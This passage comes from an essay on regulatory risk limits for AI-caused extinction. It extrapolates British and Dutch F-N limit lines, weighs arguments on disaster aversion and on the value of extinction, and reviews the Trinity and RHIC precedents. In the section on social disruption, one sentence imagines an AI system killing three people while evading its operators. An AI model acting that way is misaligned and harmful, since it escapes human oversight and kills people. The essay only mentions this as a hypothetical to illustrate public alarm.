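Counting all 10¹⁶ people instead of only the living raises N by a factor of 1.25 million, which lowers the slope-1 limits by the same factor and the slope-2 limits by its square. The choice of slope still affects the limit more than the inclusion of future people does. R2P2's slope-1 line with all 10¹⁶ people included is 64,000 times more lenient than the Dutch slope-2 line with only the living.

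British nuclear policy gives some support for counting later generations. HSE wrote in 1992 that policy since the earliest days of civil nuclear power had been to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people now. It also reported that discounting the cost of future health effects had been regarded as inappropriate. Under this approach, a death from buried waste in 300 years would count as much as one today.

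This policy protects people who will exist and might develop cancer, whereas the future people lost through extinction would never exist. An F-N curve counts people an accident kills, so including people who are never born requires the further premise that preventing a life is as bad as ending one, or at least comparably bad. Neither the British nor the Dutch rules supply that premise.

Anyone who accepts the premise must also decide whether to count lost descendants at the anchor, since some of the 50 people killed in R2P2's accident would have had children. If every death counted for the same number of lost descendants, in a small accident or in extinction, the ratio between the two death tolls would be unchanged and so would the limit. The stricter figures therefore require that extinction loses more descendants per death. That seems right, because after an ordinary accident the survivors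 carry on the population, but it means that the 10¹⁶ measures how far extinction differs in kind from other accidents. Nobody can estimate that number well, and at a slope of 2 an error of a factor of 1,000 in N changes the limit by a factor of a million.

### Scaling the anchor to the world

The anchors come from countries with far fewer people than the world. One could argue that a disaster should be judged relative to the size of the population that suffers it, so a limit for the world could allow more deaths than a limit for the Netherlands.

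The effect is easiest to see in the Delft method behind the Dutch line, which starts with a national allowance. For a single source of risk that would kill N people, the allowance gives

p ≤ [100β / (kN)]²

With β = 1, the value for driving a car, and k = 3, the limit for 8 billion deaths is [100 / (3 × 8 × 10⁹)]², or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ a year. TU Delft gives the Dutch population as 17 million. The world has about 470 times as many people, so scaling the allowance of 100 by population raises it to 47,000. The limit then becomes about 3.8 × 10⁻¹² a year, more than 200,000 times the first figure.

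The world's population cancels out of this result. When the allowance grows in proportion to N, the formula becomes [100 / (3 × 17 million)]², the probability that the original rule would permit for an event that killed everyone in the Netherlands. Scaling therefore treats human extinction as no worse for the world than the death of every Dutch person would be for the Netherlands. The resulting limit is, by coincidence, within a factor of about three of R2P2's slope-1 limit.

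A β of 1 is generous, because it is the value for driving, which is partly voluntary and benefits the driver. With a β of 0.01, TU Delft's value for living near a factory, both limits are 10,000 times lower: 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ before scaling and 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ after.

HSE's anchor of 50 deaths can also be scaled from Britain's population of roughly 70 million to the world's. If 50 deaths matter as much to Britain as about 5,700 would to the world, the slope-1 limit for extinction rises from 1 in 800 billion to about 1 in 7 billion a year.

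The case for scaling is weaker for the British rule than for the Dutch method. The Delft engineers deliberately started from a national total. The Canvey limit concerned one local community. When HSE's advisers extended it to roads and railways, they wanted no population beside a route to face a higher societal risk than the people of Canvey did, and they did not take the country's size into account.

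Scaling the limit by population also has an odd consequence for ordinary accidents. India would get an allowance more than 80 times the Dutch one, and if it divided into smaller states, each would have to apply a stricter limit to the same plants. A larger total is reasonable for chemical works, because a larger country has more of them. But there is only one human population to lose, so the number of plants in the world is no reason to accept a higher chance of extinction.

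### One limit for several developers

If R2P2's slope-1 figure of 1 in 800 billion a year is the total for all AI, ten developers with equal shares could each impose a risk of at most 1 in 8 trillion a year. HSE's individual limit for the public would likewise fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for each developer. An eleventh developer would then have no share unless the others gave up part of theirs.

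In 1988 HSE proposed a shared limit for nuclear power, under which a whole programme of modern reactors should cause at most one considerable accident in 10,000 years. Divided equally among 20 reactors, that is 1 in 200,000 a year for each. In its 1992 revision, HSE still held that the risk from the whole "family" of reactors mattered, but replaced the shared limit with one for each plant.

That decision was practical, but it leaves nobody responsible for the total risk. HSE saw the same problem in planning advice. Over 15 years it had assessed more than 5,000 proposed developments near hazardous sites. Each would have added very little to the national risk, but HSE warned that together they would eventually add a significant amount if nobody controlled them. An AI regulator that judged each new model separately could likewise approve a long series of negligible risks.

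HSE's advisers also had a way to share risk by volume. They multiplied the risk per tonne of dangerous goods at Canvey by the tonnage handled in all of Britain, which gave a national level above which the risk deserved special study. They couldn't decide whether a risk above that level was intolerable. For AI, a regulator could use computing power or usage instead of tonnes, which would be fairer to small developers than equal shares. But under the advisers' method the total grows with the trade, so for extinction the regulator would have to fix the total first and then divide it.

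The Dutch line reproduces the official figure by assuming that 1,000 plants share a total risk allowance. If only one system in the world could cause extinction, one could fairly argue that it should get the whole allowance, which would raise the limit from 1.6 × 10⁻²³ to 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ a year.

A common cause of failure makes the Dutch limit stricter for chemical plants, because the death tolls add up when ten plants fail together. But if ten AI systems share a flaw that would make them all kill everyone at the same moment, the toll is still 8 billion, and the total probability is no higher than for one system. If the flaws are independent, the total probability is almost ten times as high. A regulator who doesn't know how far the flaws overlap should divide the limit by ten, because that is safe in either case.

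No single country controls the total risk, either. In 1992 HSE left French reactors out of its calculations, although an accident at some of them could have affected southern England. It treated their risk as one that already existed and that Britain in effect accepted. Only part of Britain was exposed to that risk, whereas a foreign AI system that could cause extinction would endanger everyone in Britain as much as a domestic one. A national regulator that ignored foreign developers could therefore divide a limit among domestic developers when foreign ones had already used it up.

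### A single irreversible decision

A developer that releases a system nobody can recall may be taking most of the risk at once, and a yearly limit doesn't directly cap that risk. Multiplying the yearly limit by the number of years the activity is meant to last gives a limit for the whole period, as long as the product stays small. Over ten years, R2P2's slope-1 limit becomes 1 in 80 billion, and the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. But a longer period then permits a larger risk on the day of release. Engineers set limits both per period and per event, and *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects examples from several industries. For grandstands and concert halls, a European standard corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 10 million over one year, or about 1 in 120,000 over 50 years. American rules for space flights apply to each launch, and allow a risk of 1 in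 a million to the most endangered member of the public. A limit per launch suits an irreversible decision better, because nobody can loosen it by assuming a longer lifetime. But it does not restrict the number of launches, so a regulator would also have to cap the total risk from all such decisions.

### Should anyone extend the lines this far?

There is a good case against extending the lines that far. HSE's advisers plotted their limits on a graph labelled from 10 to 1,000 deaths, and extinction is nearly seven factors of ten beyond the upper end. HSE warned in R2P2 that its societal criteria might not apply even to a burst dam. FERC (2020), the American regulator of hydroelectric dams, adapted HSE's general framework but has its own F-N guideline for dams.

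HSE was also cautious about transferring limits between similar hazards. It thought the ports study was justified in applying the Canvey limit elsewhere because the hazards were alike. Road and rail carried some of the same substances, but HSE admitted that their totals had "rather tenuous links" with the original benchmark. It added that there might well be scope to extend the approach to other types of hazard, but AI is much less like the hazards at Canvey than a train carrying chlorine is.

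In 1992, HSE assessed nuclear power using a reference accident rather than a slope. It chose an accident that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, compared its frequency with the figure for Canvey, and then allowed for much larger and exceedingly improbable events, but gave no formula for doing so. The lack of a formula is understandable, because part of what makes a risk of losing 1,000 people tolerable is that society would survive to treat the injured, hold an inquiry and change its rules.

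These objections are strong enough that nobody should present 1 in 800 billion a year as Britain's limit for extinction. The calculation is still useful as a test of consistency. Someone who accepts 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, and believes that 8 billion deaths are at least proportionally worse, must also accept a limit no higher than 1 in 800 billion. Anyone who accepts the first figure but wants a higher limit for extinction has to say at what number of deaths the proportionality stops holding.

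We can also work backwards from a tolerated chance of extinction to the slope it implies. Suppose someone accepts R2P2's anchor and would tolerate a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year. The line through those two points has a slope of 0.28, so an accident with ten times the deaths need only be about half as frequent to be tolerable. If they would tolerate 1 in 10,000, the slope is 0.04, and the deadlier accident need only be about 8 per cent less frequent. Someone might defend such a view by saying that the benefits of AI are unusually large, or that the death toll shouldn't matter much. But it differs greatly from how HSE or the Dutch government treats industrial accidents.

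Even without extrapolation, the criteria imply some limits on extinction risk. R2P2's criterion covers events that kill 50 or more people, so if it applies to AI at all, it rules out an extinction risk above 1 in 5,000 a year. The advisers' line for ports allows 1 in 10,000 a year at 1,000 deaths, where their graph ends. The Dutch and Hong Kong rules allow 1 in a billion at the same death toll. None of these lines rises as the number of deaths increases, so each figure is the most that rule could allow for extinction. The risk that remains in Jones's baseline, about 1 in 1,500 a year, is above all of these limits.

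## Is extra weight on large disasters justified, and do limit lines decide consistently?

Raising the slope of a limit line from 1 to 2 makes the limit for extinction many millions of times stricter. The usual reason for the steeper slope is that one large accident does more harm than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Most people in experiments don't judge accidents that way, and a steeper line is a poor way to express the view that extinction is uniquely bad. Limit lines of any slope are also logically inconsistent, because two plants that each fail the test can pass it when a regulator assesses them together.

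### The harm behind a slope

Suppose that an accident with N deaths does N^a units of harm, where one unit is the harm from a single death. Economists call such a formula a disutility function. If a regulator wants to cap the yearly harm from accidents of any given size at C, it must require

F × N^a ≤ C

Dividing by N^a gives the usual limit line, F = C / N^a, so the slope of the line is also the exponent in the harm function. The match is exact only for a plant with one kind of accident, because with several kinds F also includes accidents with more than N deaths.

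| Exponent a | Harm from one accident with 1,000 deaths | Harm from 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (an experimental estimate, discussed below) | 331 | 210 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 8 billion |
| 2 | 1 million | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |

With an exponent of 2, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as a million single deaths. This extra weight can lead a regulator to save fewer lives. Suppose it can prevent either one single death every year or an accident that would kill 1,000 people once in a million years on average. Under this weighting, the two measures are equally good, but over a thousand years the first saves 1,000 people on average and the second saves one.

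*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines disaster aversion as preferring a narrower spread of possible death tolls when expected deaths are the same. The definition doesn't require choosing an exponent. Any exponent above 1 implies this preference, and any exponent below 1 implies the opposite.

Their example is the American practice of keeping the President and Vice President on separate planes. If each flight has a 1 in a million chance of crashing, flying together gives a 1 in a million chance that both die. Flying separately nearly doubles the chance that at least one dies, but reduces the chance that the country loses both leaders at once to 1 in a trillion. Expected deaths are the same either way.

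The economist Thomas Schelling gave the opposite advice. He said that a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective, should all take the same one. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they fly together, hardly anyone will be left to mourn the others. Whether people should want to avoid simultaneous deaths therefore depends on what the survivors would lose.

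### Reasons to count large disasters more

A large enough disaster could destroy the hospitals, farms and courts that a society needs to recover. Rheinberger and Treich note, for example, that the courts would probably not be working after a large asteroid impact. They quote the law professor Cass Sunstein, who imagines three environmental problems. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has a 50 per cent chance of killing 400, and the third has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million. Expected deaths are 200 in each case. Sunstein would deal with the third problem first, because he thinks that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times worse for society than losing 200 people.

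This is a good argument for extra weight above the death toll at which a society can no longer cope. It gives no reason to think that an accident with 100 deaths is more than ten times as bad as one with ten, since a modern country can recover from either. The Dutch line has a slope of 2 even between ten and 100 deaths, so its designers needed a different argument.

Dread might justify giving extra weight to large disasters. Momal (2014) argues in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* that averages hide what is distinctive about disasters. A 10 per cent chance that a one-gram grain of sand falls on your head has the same expected weight as a 1 in 10,000 chance that a one-kilogram stone does, but you would try much harder to avoid the stone. The example is less persuasive for deaths, because the stone does more than a thousand times the harm of the grain, whereas the thousandth person to die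 in an accident loses no more than the first.

Momal, who works at the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, favours a rule that the engineer Farmer put forward in 1967. It gives extra weight to an accident for being rare, instead of for being large:

value of the risk = p^(1−b) × harm

where p is the probability and b is about a third. Compared with expected harm, a 1 in a million risk then counts about 100 times as much, and a 1 in a billion risk about 1,000 times. On an F-N graph, accidents of equal value lie on a line with a slope of 1/(1−b), or roughly 1.5.

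Momal tested whether experts share Farmer's view by asking colleagues how far they would have to cut an accident's probability to divide its risk by 2, 3, 5 or 10. Someone with no extra aversion would answer with the same numbers. Of the 37 people who returned questionnaires, at most 30 per cent did so throughout. The others' answers implied a b well above zero, particularly for a major accident. But many respondents found the questions extremely difficult and felt they were taking a test, and some simply squared the number in the question or multiplied it by ten. Momal calls the attempt exploratory, and it is too weak to support any particular slope.

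Farmer's rule also gives awkward results when a risk has several sources. If one AI developer imposes a 1 in a million chance of extinction and ten others impose 1 in 10 million each, the ten together impose almost the same probability as the one, but the rule values their combined risk at about twice as much.

Social disruption is the most common argument for a steep slope. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) agree that accidents can disrupt society, but they reject every formula based on the number of deaths. People treat an accident as a signal of future trouble, so one that does little direct harm may have immense consequences if it convinces the public that worse accidents are likely. An AI system that killed three people while evading its operators might cause more alarm than a factory fire that killed thirty. They would therefore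 abandon N^a and work out in detail what is likely to follow from each accident.

Their criticism is fair for ordinary accidents, where disruption can be studied separately from deaths. But neither it nor the argument from public shock has much bearing on extinction, because no one would survive to react.

### What people choose when asked

Regulators have often assumed that the public minds large accidents more than small ones that add up to the same harm. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that people appeared to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed the experiments that tested this kind of claim, and their table lists 19 results from studies in which people chose among risks to other people's lives. In 13, participants tended to prefer the risk with the wider spread of death tolls. In three they were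 disaster averse, and in three the results were mixed.

| Participants | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred students | Making accidents with one death rarer, or accidents with 300 deaths | More than 70% chose the single deaths |
| 222 people asked about the London Underground | 25 to 30 deaths in one accident, or in separate accidents | 67% thought separate accidents worse, 20% the single accident |
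| Swedish public administrators | Avoiding small traffic accidents, or large ones | About 40% chose each, and 20% had no preference |
| 22 senior French administrators | An accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths, and a 1 in 10 chance of one with ten deaths | Strong aversion to the larger accidents |

In Slovic and colleagues' study, students chose to prevent single deaths even though making the large accidents rarer would have cut expected deaths by a tenth. The French administrators were responsible for local safety, and Rheinberger and Treich suspect that these officials also had the constraints of their jobs in mind.

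*Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) measured the exponent. In one task, participants compared pairs of gambles with up to 100 deaths and stated the number of deaths that would make the two equally bad. Each answer went into the next pair, which produced a series of death tolls whose harm, by that person's answers, rose in equal steps. Most people's answers implied an exponent below 1. In another task, participants chose among options that differed in how often road accidents happened and how many people they killed. The exponent that best fitted their choices was 0.84, which makes six deaths in one accident about as bad as 4.5 separate deaths. The study also found no disaster aversion among hazard experts.

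The participants told Rheinberger that the authorities should be held responsible for a long series of small accidents, but they regarded rare large ones as random acts. People might judge an AI disaster differently, because a developer that had deliberately built a dangerous system could not easily attribute the disaster to chance.

Aversion to large accidents depends on the type of hazard. A study of electricity generation found aversion to nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths, because participants focused on the size of the accident and paid little attention to its probability. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dread nuclear accidents and have little control over them, whereas road accidents are familiar and drivers can act to avoid them. AI is closer to nuclear power in both respects.

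Wording can reverse people's preferences. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One was certain to save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. In a later study that stated both the deaths and the lives saved, 43 per cent chose the certain option. Because these preferences change with the description, a regulator can't use them to set an exponent.

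Most of these experiments also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, all of them hypothetical, and participants usually didn't have to consider what safety would cost. A study by Sunstein went up to 200 million deaths, and its participants still weren't disaster averse, but they may have been unable to imagine the difference between such large numbers. Psychologists call this numbing, and have found that people care less about saving a given number of lives when more lives are at risk. Building numbing into a safety limit would be a mistake. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that the public wants steep limit lines, but they can't show whether extra weight is morally right.

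### Equal risks and shared fates

Fairness can conflict with disaster aversion even when only two people are at risk. Suppose that somebody tosses a coin to decide what happens to them:

| Arrangement | Heads | Tails | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die | 1 in 2 for each | 1 |
| The coin picks the victim | Ann dies | Bob dies | 1 in 2 for each | 1 |
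| Bob is doomed | Bob dies | Bob dies | 0 for Ann, 1 for Bob | 1 |

Nearly everyone would object to dooming Bob in advance, although the total harm is the same. The harder choice is between the shared fate and letting the coin pick the victim. With an exponent of 2, the shared fate, a half chance that both die, does ½ × 2² = 2 units of harm on average, while picking one victim does 1 unit, so a disaster-averse planner prefers that exactly one of them die. Someone who cares about equality after the toss, or who wants to spare either of them from losing the other, prefers the shared fate.

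Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that disaster aversion also conflicts with giving people equal risks in advance. Suppose Ann and Bob face independent dangers. If each has a 1 in 2 chance of dying, both die with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If Ann's risk is 1/4 and Bob's is 3/4, both die with probability 3/16. Expected deaths are one in either case, but equal risks make it more likely that both die and more likely that both live. A planner who prefers equal risks, and who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must prefer the wider spread in the number of deaths.

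Keeney's proof assumes that the dangers are independent. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies, they face equal risks and exactly one person dies, so a planner who could link people's fates in this way would avoid the conflict. But nobody can arrange for a chemical plant or an AI system to kill one person only if it spares another.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested which concern is stronger. Participants chose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each of the 100. The independent risks carry about a 1 in 4 chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 participants, 100 chose the certain death, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 chose the independent risks.

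Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders who would otherwise each have a 15 per cent chance of dying. An equal dose would reduce everyone's risk to 10 per cent. Giving the whole supply to the 50 northerners would reduce their risk to 5 per cent and leave the southerners at 15. Both plans lead to ten expected deaths, but the equal dose has a slightly wider spread of possible death tolls. All but one of the 53 participants chose the equal dose. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against disaster aversion, but the participants also said which plan was fairer, and their answers to the two questions were almost identical. They probably chose on fairness and didn't notice the spread.

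A disaster-averse planner can also make everyone worse off. Suppose the shared fate is now a 49 per cent chance that Ann and Bob both die. Each of them would prefer that to a coin toss that picks one victim, which gives each a 50 per cent risk. But with an exponent of 2, the shared fate counts as 0.49 × 4 = 1.96 units of harm and the coin toss as 1, so the planner would choose the coin toss. It would be hard to explain to Ann and Bob why both should accept a higher chance of death so that they won't die together.

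Rheinberger and Treich observe that outcomes are most equal when nobody dies or everybody does. Someone who cared only about humanity sharing the same fate would therefore prefer a coin toss that might kill all 8 billion people to a lottery certain to kill 4 billion. Schelling's family has a reason to fly together because other people will carry on without them, but nobody would carry on after extinction. The lottery's survivors would suffer terribly but could still recover.

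### Is extinction a break in the scale?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so if anyone survives to rebuild, almost all of human history could still be to come.

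A steeper limit line can't express this view. With an exponent of 1, the last 1 per cent of deaths contributes 1 per cent of the total harm, and with an exponent of 2 it contributes about 2 per cent. For the last 1 per cent to contribute more than half, 0.99^a must be less than 0.5, which requires an exponent of at least 69. On a line with that slope, an accident with 20 deaths would have to be about 6 × 10²⁰ times rarer than one with ten. Someone who agrees with Parfit should leave the slope alone and add a separate amount of harm, V, when nobody survives:

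harm = N^a, or N^a + V if everyone dies

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction on more than 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Most of those asked the basic question answered as he predicted, and only about a quarter thought the difference between 80 and 100 per cent was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, or described a catastrophe that sterilised people without killing them. It rose to about three-quarters when they said the survivors' descendants would have an extremely good future.

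These answers suggest that most people think first about the victims and don't consider the lost future unless somebody mentions it. That weakens the case for treating their first answer as a firm moral belief. But the description of an extremely good future also presented as fact something that nobody can promise.

On the contrary view, only the people who die count, because people who never exist lose nothing and their absence harms nobody. Killing 100 per cent of people rather than 99 per cent then adds 80 million deaths to 7.92 billion, and V is zero. This view fits the regulators' practice of counting only the dead.

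Its main difficulty is a catastrophe that painlessly makes everyone infertile. This would add nothing to the death count, but few people would call it harmless. A defender could reply that the living would suffer from having no children and from growing old with no younger people to look after them. That explains some of the harm, but not why many people would still regret the end of humanity if the last generation lived comfortably and didn't mind.

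Some economists have priced extinction without an exponent or a separate V. Rheinberger and Treich report that the judge Richard Posner multiplied a future population of 12 billion by $28 million per life and got $336 quadrillion. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. His figure per life is 3.5 times the roughly $8 million that American environmental regulators were using when Rheinberger and Treich wrote, but Parfit's view would require a much larger premium.

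### Infinite harm

If the worst outcome has a finite value, society should give up only a limited amount to prevent it. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) calculates this limit for people who maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. In a simple version, survival is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and extinction has probability p. The expected value is 1 − p, so society should sacrifice at most a fraction p of its welfare to remove the danger, or a millionth for a 1 in a million risk.

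Someone who finds this limit too low might assign extinction infinite harm, but that would forbid every option with any chance of extinction, however small, including the alternatives to AI. A ban on AI would still leave the risk from asteroids. Options with a 1 in 10 and a 1 in 10 trillion chance of extinction would also have the same infinite expected harm, so the calculation would give no reason to choose the safer one.

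A regulator could restore the ranking by comparing extinction probabilities first and considering other harms only to break ties. But exact ties hardly ever occur, so deaths short of extinction would almost never affect the decision. A regulator following this rule would accept the certain death of a billion people to avoid an increase in extinction risk of one part in 10³⁰.

A finite V avoids both problems because it sets an exchange rate between extinction and other harms. If extinction counts as 10¹⁶ deaths, a billion certain deaths are as bad as a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction. Many people would find even that rate hard to accept, but they can argue for a different one.

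Expected harm can also be infinite when every possible outcome is finite. Momal recalls a coin game in which the prize is 2 if heads first comes up on the first toss, 4 if it first comes up on the second, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible prize adds 1 to the average prize, which is therefore infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can fail for climate catastrophes for a similar reason, because their probabilities may shrink too slowly as the losses grow. The expected number of deaths among people now alive can't be infinite, since no accident can kill more than 8 billion people, but expected harm could be if V had no upper limit.

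### How a line can fail the safer plant

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that limit lines are a bad way to decide which plants are tolerable, whatever slope the regulator chooses. Their objection starts from the fact that the test uses only one number, the largest ratio of the plant's frequency to the limit across all death tolls. The plant passes if this ratio is no more than 1.

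Take the line F = 0.01 / N, up to 1,000 deaths, and two plants that can't kill more people than that. One plant's curve lies exactly on the line at every death toll. The other has only one kind of accident, which kills 1,000 people:

| | Curve on the line everywhere | One kind of accident |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of 1,000 deaths, per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 in 100,000 |
| Largest ratio of frequency to limit | 1 | 1.2 |
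| Verdict | Pass | Fail |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.075 | 0.012 |

The expected number of deaths from the plant on the line is the sum of F for every death toll from 1 to 1,000, because an accident that kills N people is counted once at each number up to N. That sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075. The plant that passes therefore kills six times as many people on average as the one that fails.

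The failing plant is slightly more likely to kill 1,000 people, but disaster aversion justifies the verdict only if harm rises with at least about the sixth power of N, which is far above any slope that a regulator uses. With harm equal to N², the plant on the line does about 19.9 units of harm a year and the failing plant does 12.

The verdict is easier to defend at the scale of extinction. If the same line ran to 8 billion deaths, a system lying on it everywhere would cause about 0.23 expected deaths a year. A system whose only possible accident was extinction, with a frequency 1.2 times the limit, would cause 0.012 and fail. But this second system would be more likely to end humanity. Someone who accepts Parfit's view could agree that it is the worse of the two, provided that the separate harm V is equivalent to more than roughly 900 billion deaths.

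### When two failures make a pass

Evans and Verlander think inconsistency is the more serious fault. They argue that two systems that are each just tolerable should also be just tolerable together, under the sum of their limits. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a case where this fails. The limit for each system is 1/N a year. One system kills ten people once in ten years, and the other kills 100 people once in a hundred years, so each just meets its limit.

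The combined limit is 2/N. In the combined system, accidents with ten or more deaths happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, which gives a ratio of 0.55. At 100 deaths the ratio is 0.5. The largest ratio is therefore 0.55, and the combined system appears to be well within the limit, although neither part has become safer.

The fault can let two systems that fail separately pass together. If both accidents become 50 per cent more frequent, each system exceeds its own limit by half, but the largest ratio for the two together is only 0.825, so the regulator would have to call them tolerable. If the regulator instead kept a single limit of 1/N for the combined system, the original pair would fail, with a ratio of 1.1. An owner could change the result by redrawing the site boundary.

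The inconsistency arises because the two systems reach their limits at different death tolls. It disappears if extinction is the only accident either system can cause. Both then reach their limits at 8 billion deaths, and the ratio stays at 1 when the regulator adds the risks and the limits together. But AI systems could also cause smaller disasters, and a developer with several models might benefit from having a regulator assess them as one.

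The Delft formula behind the Dutch line has a similar weakness because it depends on standard deviations. If two independent hazards have equal standard deviations, their combined standard deviation is only about 1.4 times that of either one. Two such hazards, each at its limit, therefore fall below the sum of the limits when combined.

### Minimising expected harm instead

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises expected disutility, or average harm. The regulator multiplies each accident's frequency by its harm and adds the results. To set a limit, it compares this total with a threshold. Every accident then affects the result, and the totals for separate systems can be added. In the example from Evans and Høj, with harm proportional to deaths, each system causes one expected death a year and the pair causes two, which equals the sum of their limits.

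A disaster-averse regulator can use the same rule with an exponent above 1. The regulator could also multiply the weighted deaths by the value of preventing a fatality and compare the result with the cost of a safety measure, as some researchers have proposed. Standard cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, gives large disasters no extra weight.

The regulator still has to choose an exponent and, for extinction, a value for V. If V is very large, the total depends almost entirely on one probability that nobody has observed. Because the worst accident has no separate ceiling, a developer whose AI system prevented enough small accidents could also increase the chance of extinction without raising its total. HSE's objection to letting benefits justify an intolerable risk also applies here.

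Defenders of limit lines can say that the lines were never meant to make the whole decision. In practice, according to Rheinberger and Treich, regulators first discard the options that fail the tolerability test and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. A line is also quick to apply, and the graph clearly shows which accidents are too frequent. Rheinberger and Treich still object that a test without a sound theoretical basis is a poor foundation for any regulatory decision.

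Whether the defence works depends on what the regulator does with a plant that crosses the line. If the regulator rejects it at once, as in the example with 1,000 deaths, nobody compares its 0.012 expected deaths with the other plant's 0.075. The Dutch reference value is better suited to screening because an authority may exceed it with good reason, and so can still approve a plant that was wrongly failed. Plants that pass also need a second look, since a curve can lie just under the line everywhere and still represent far more expected deaths than one that crosses it once.

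## What limits were applied to earlier risks to all humanity?

There is no good evidence that anyone has set a formal limit on the chance of destroying humanity and then held an experiment to it. Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, reportedly set a limit of three in a million, but that figure is poorly supported. Kent proposed a limit of about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year for the Brookhaven collider, which he derived from British rules on nuclear waste.

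### Three in a million

Early in the bomb project, calculations suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy from each fusion would set off more. Robert Oppenheimer took this worry to Arthur Compton, according to Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer*. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that the two men decided to continue while trying to quantify the risk, because they feared that German scientists were also building a bomb.

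The limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, published 14 years after the first bomb test, Trinity. She reported that Compton would have called off the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

It is hard to see what calculation that could have been, because the Los Alamos analysis Kent describes contains no probability of catastrophe, nor any result from which someone could work one out. In it, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued from established physics that nobody could reasonably expect nitrogen fusion to spread. They thought a reaction that consumed the whole atmosphere even less likely, and reactions in steam from the oceans less dangerous still. They left a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work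 because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original work, about the puzzle. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so the analysis did not support any statement about probabilities. He thought Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

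Kent still infers that Compton probably said it, because Compton apparently never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. If so, Compton thought that a real risk of about three in a million was on the borderline of what the war justified. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. But a remark in an interview 14 years later is poor evidence that the project applied a threshold. The limit and the result were also suspiciously close, and Compton may have remembered one figure and turned it into two. Some researchers now want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant" for their own systems, a name that gives the original number more credibility than its origin supports.

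### How a strangelet might destroy the Earth

The collider scare began in 1999 after a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), the new machine at Brookhaven, might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to allay that fear but, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, he then mentioned that the machine might produce strangelets. He called a disaster "not plausible", but *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger.

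Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the committee's revised report, list four conditions for a disaster:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest.
- A collision can make such a lump.
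- The lump has a negative charge.

The charge matters because a positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly like any other nucleus. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then attract the next. The committee knew of no absolute barrier to this growth, which might end with the Earth compressed into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

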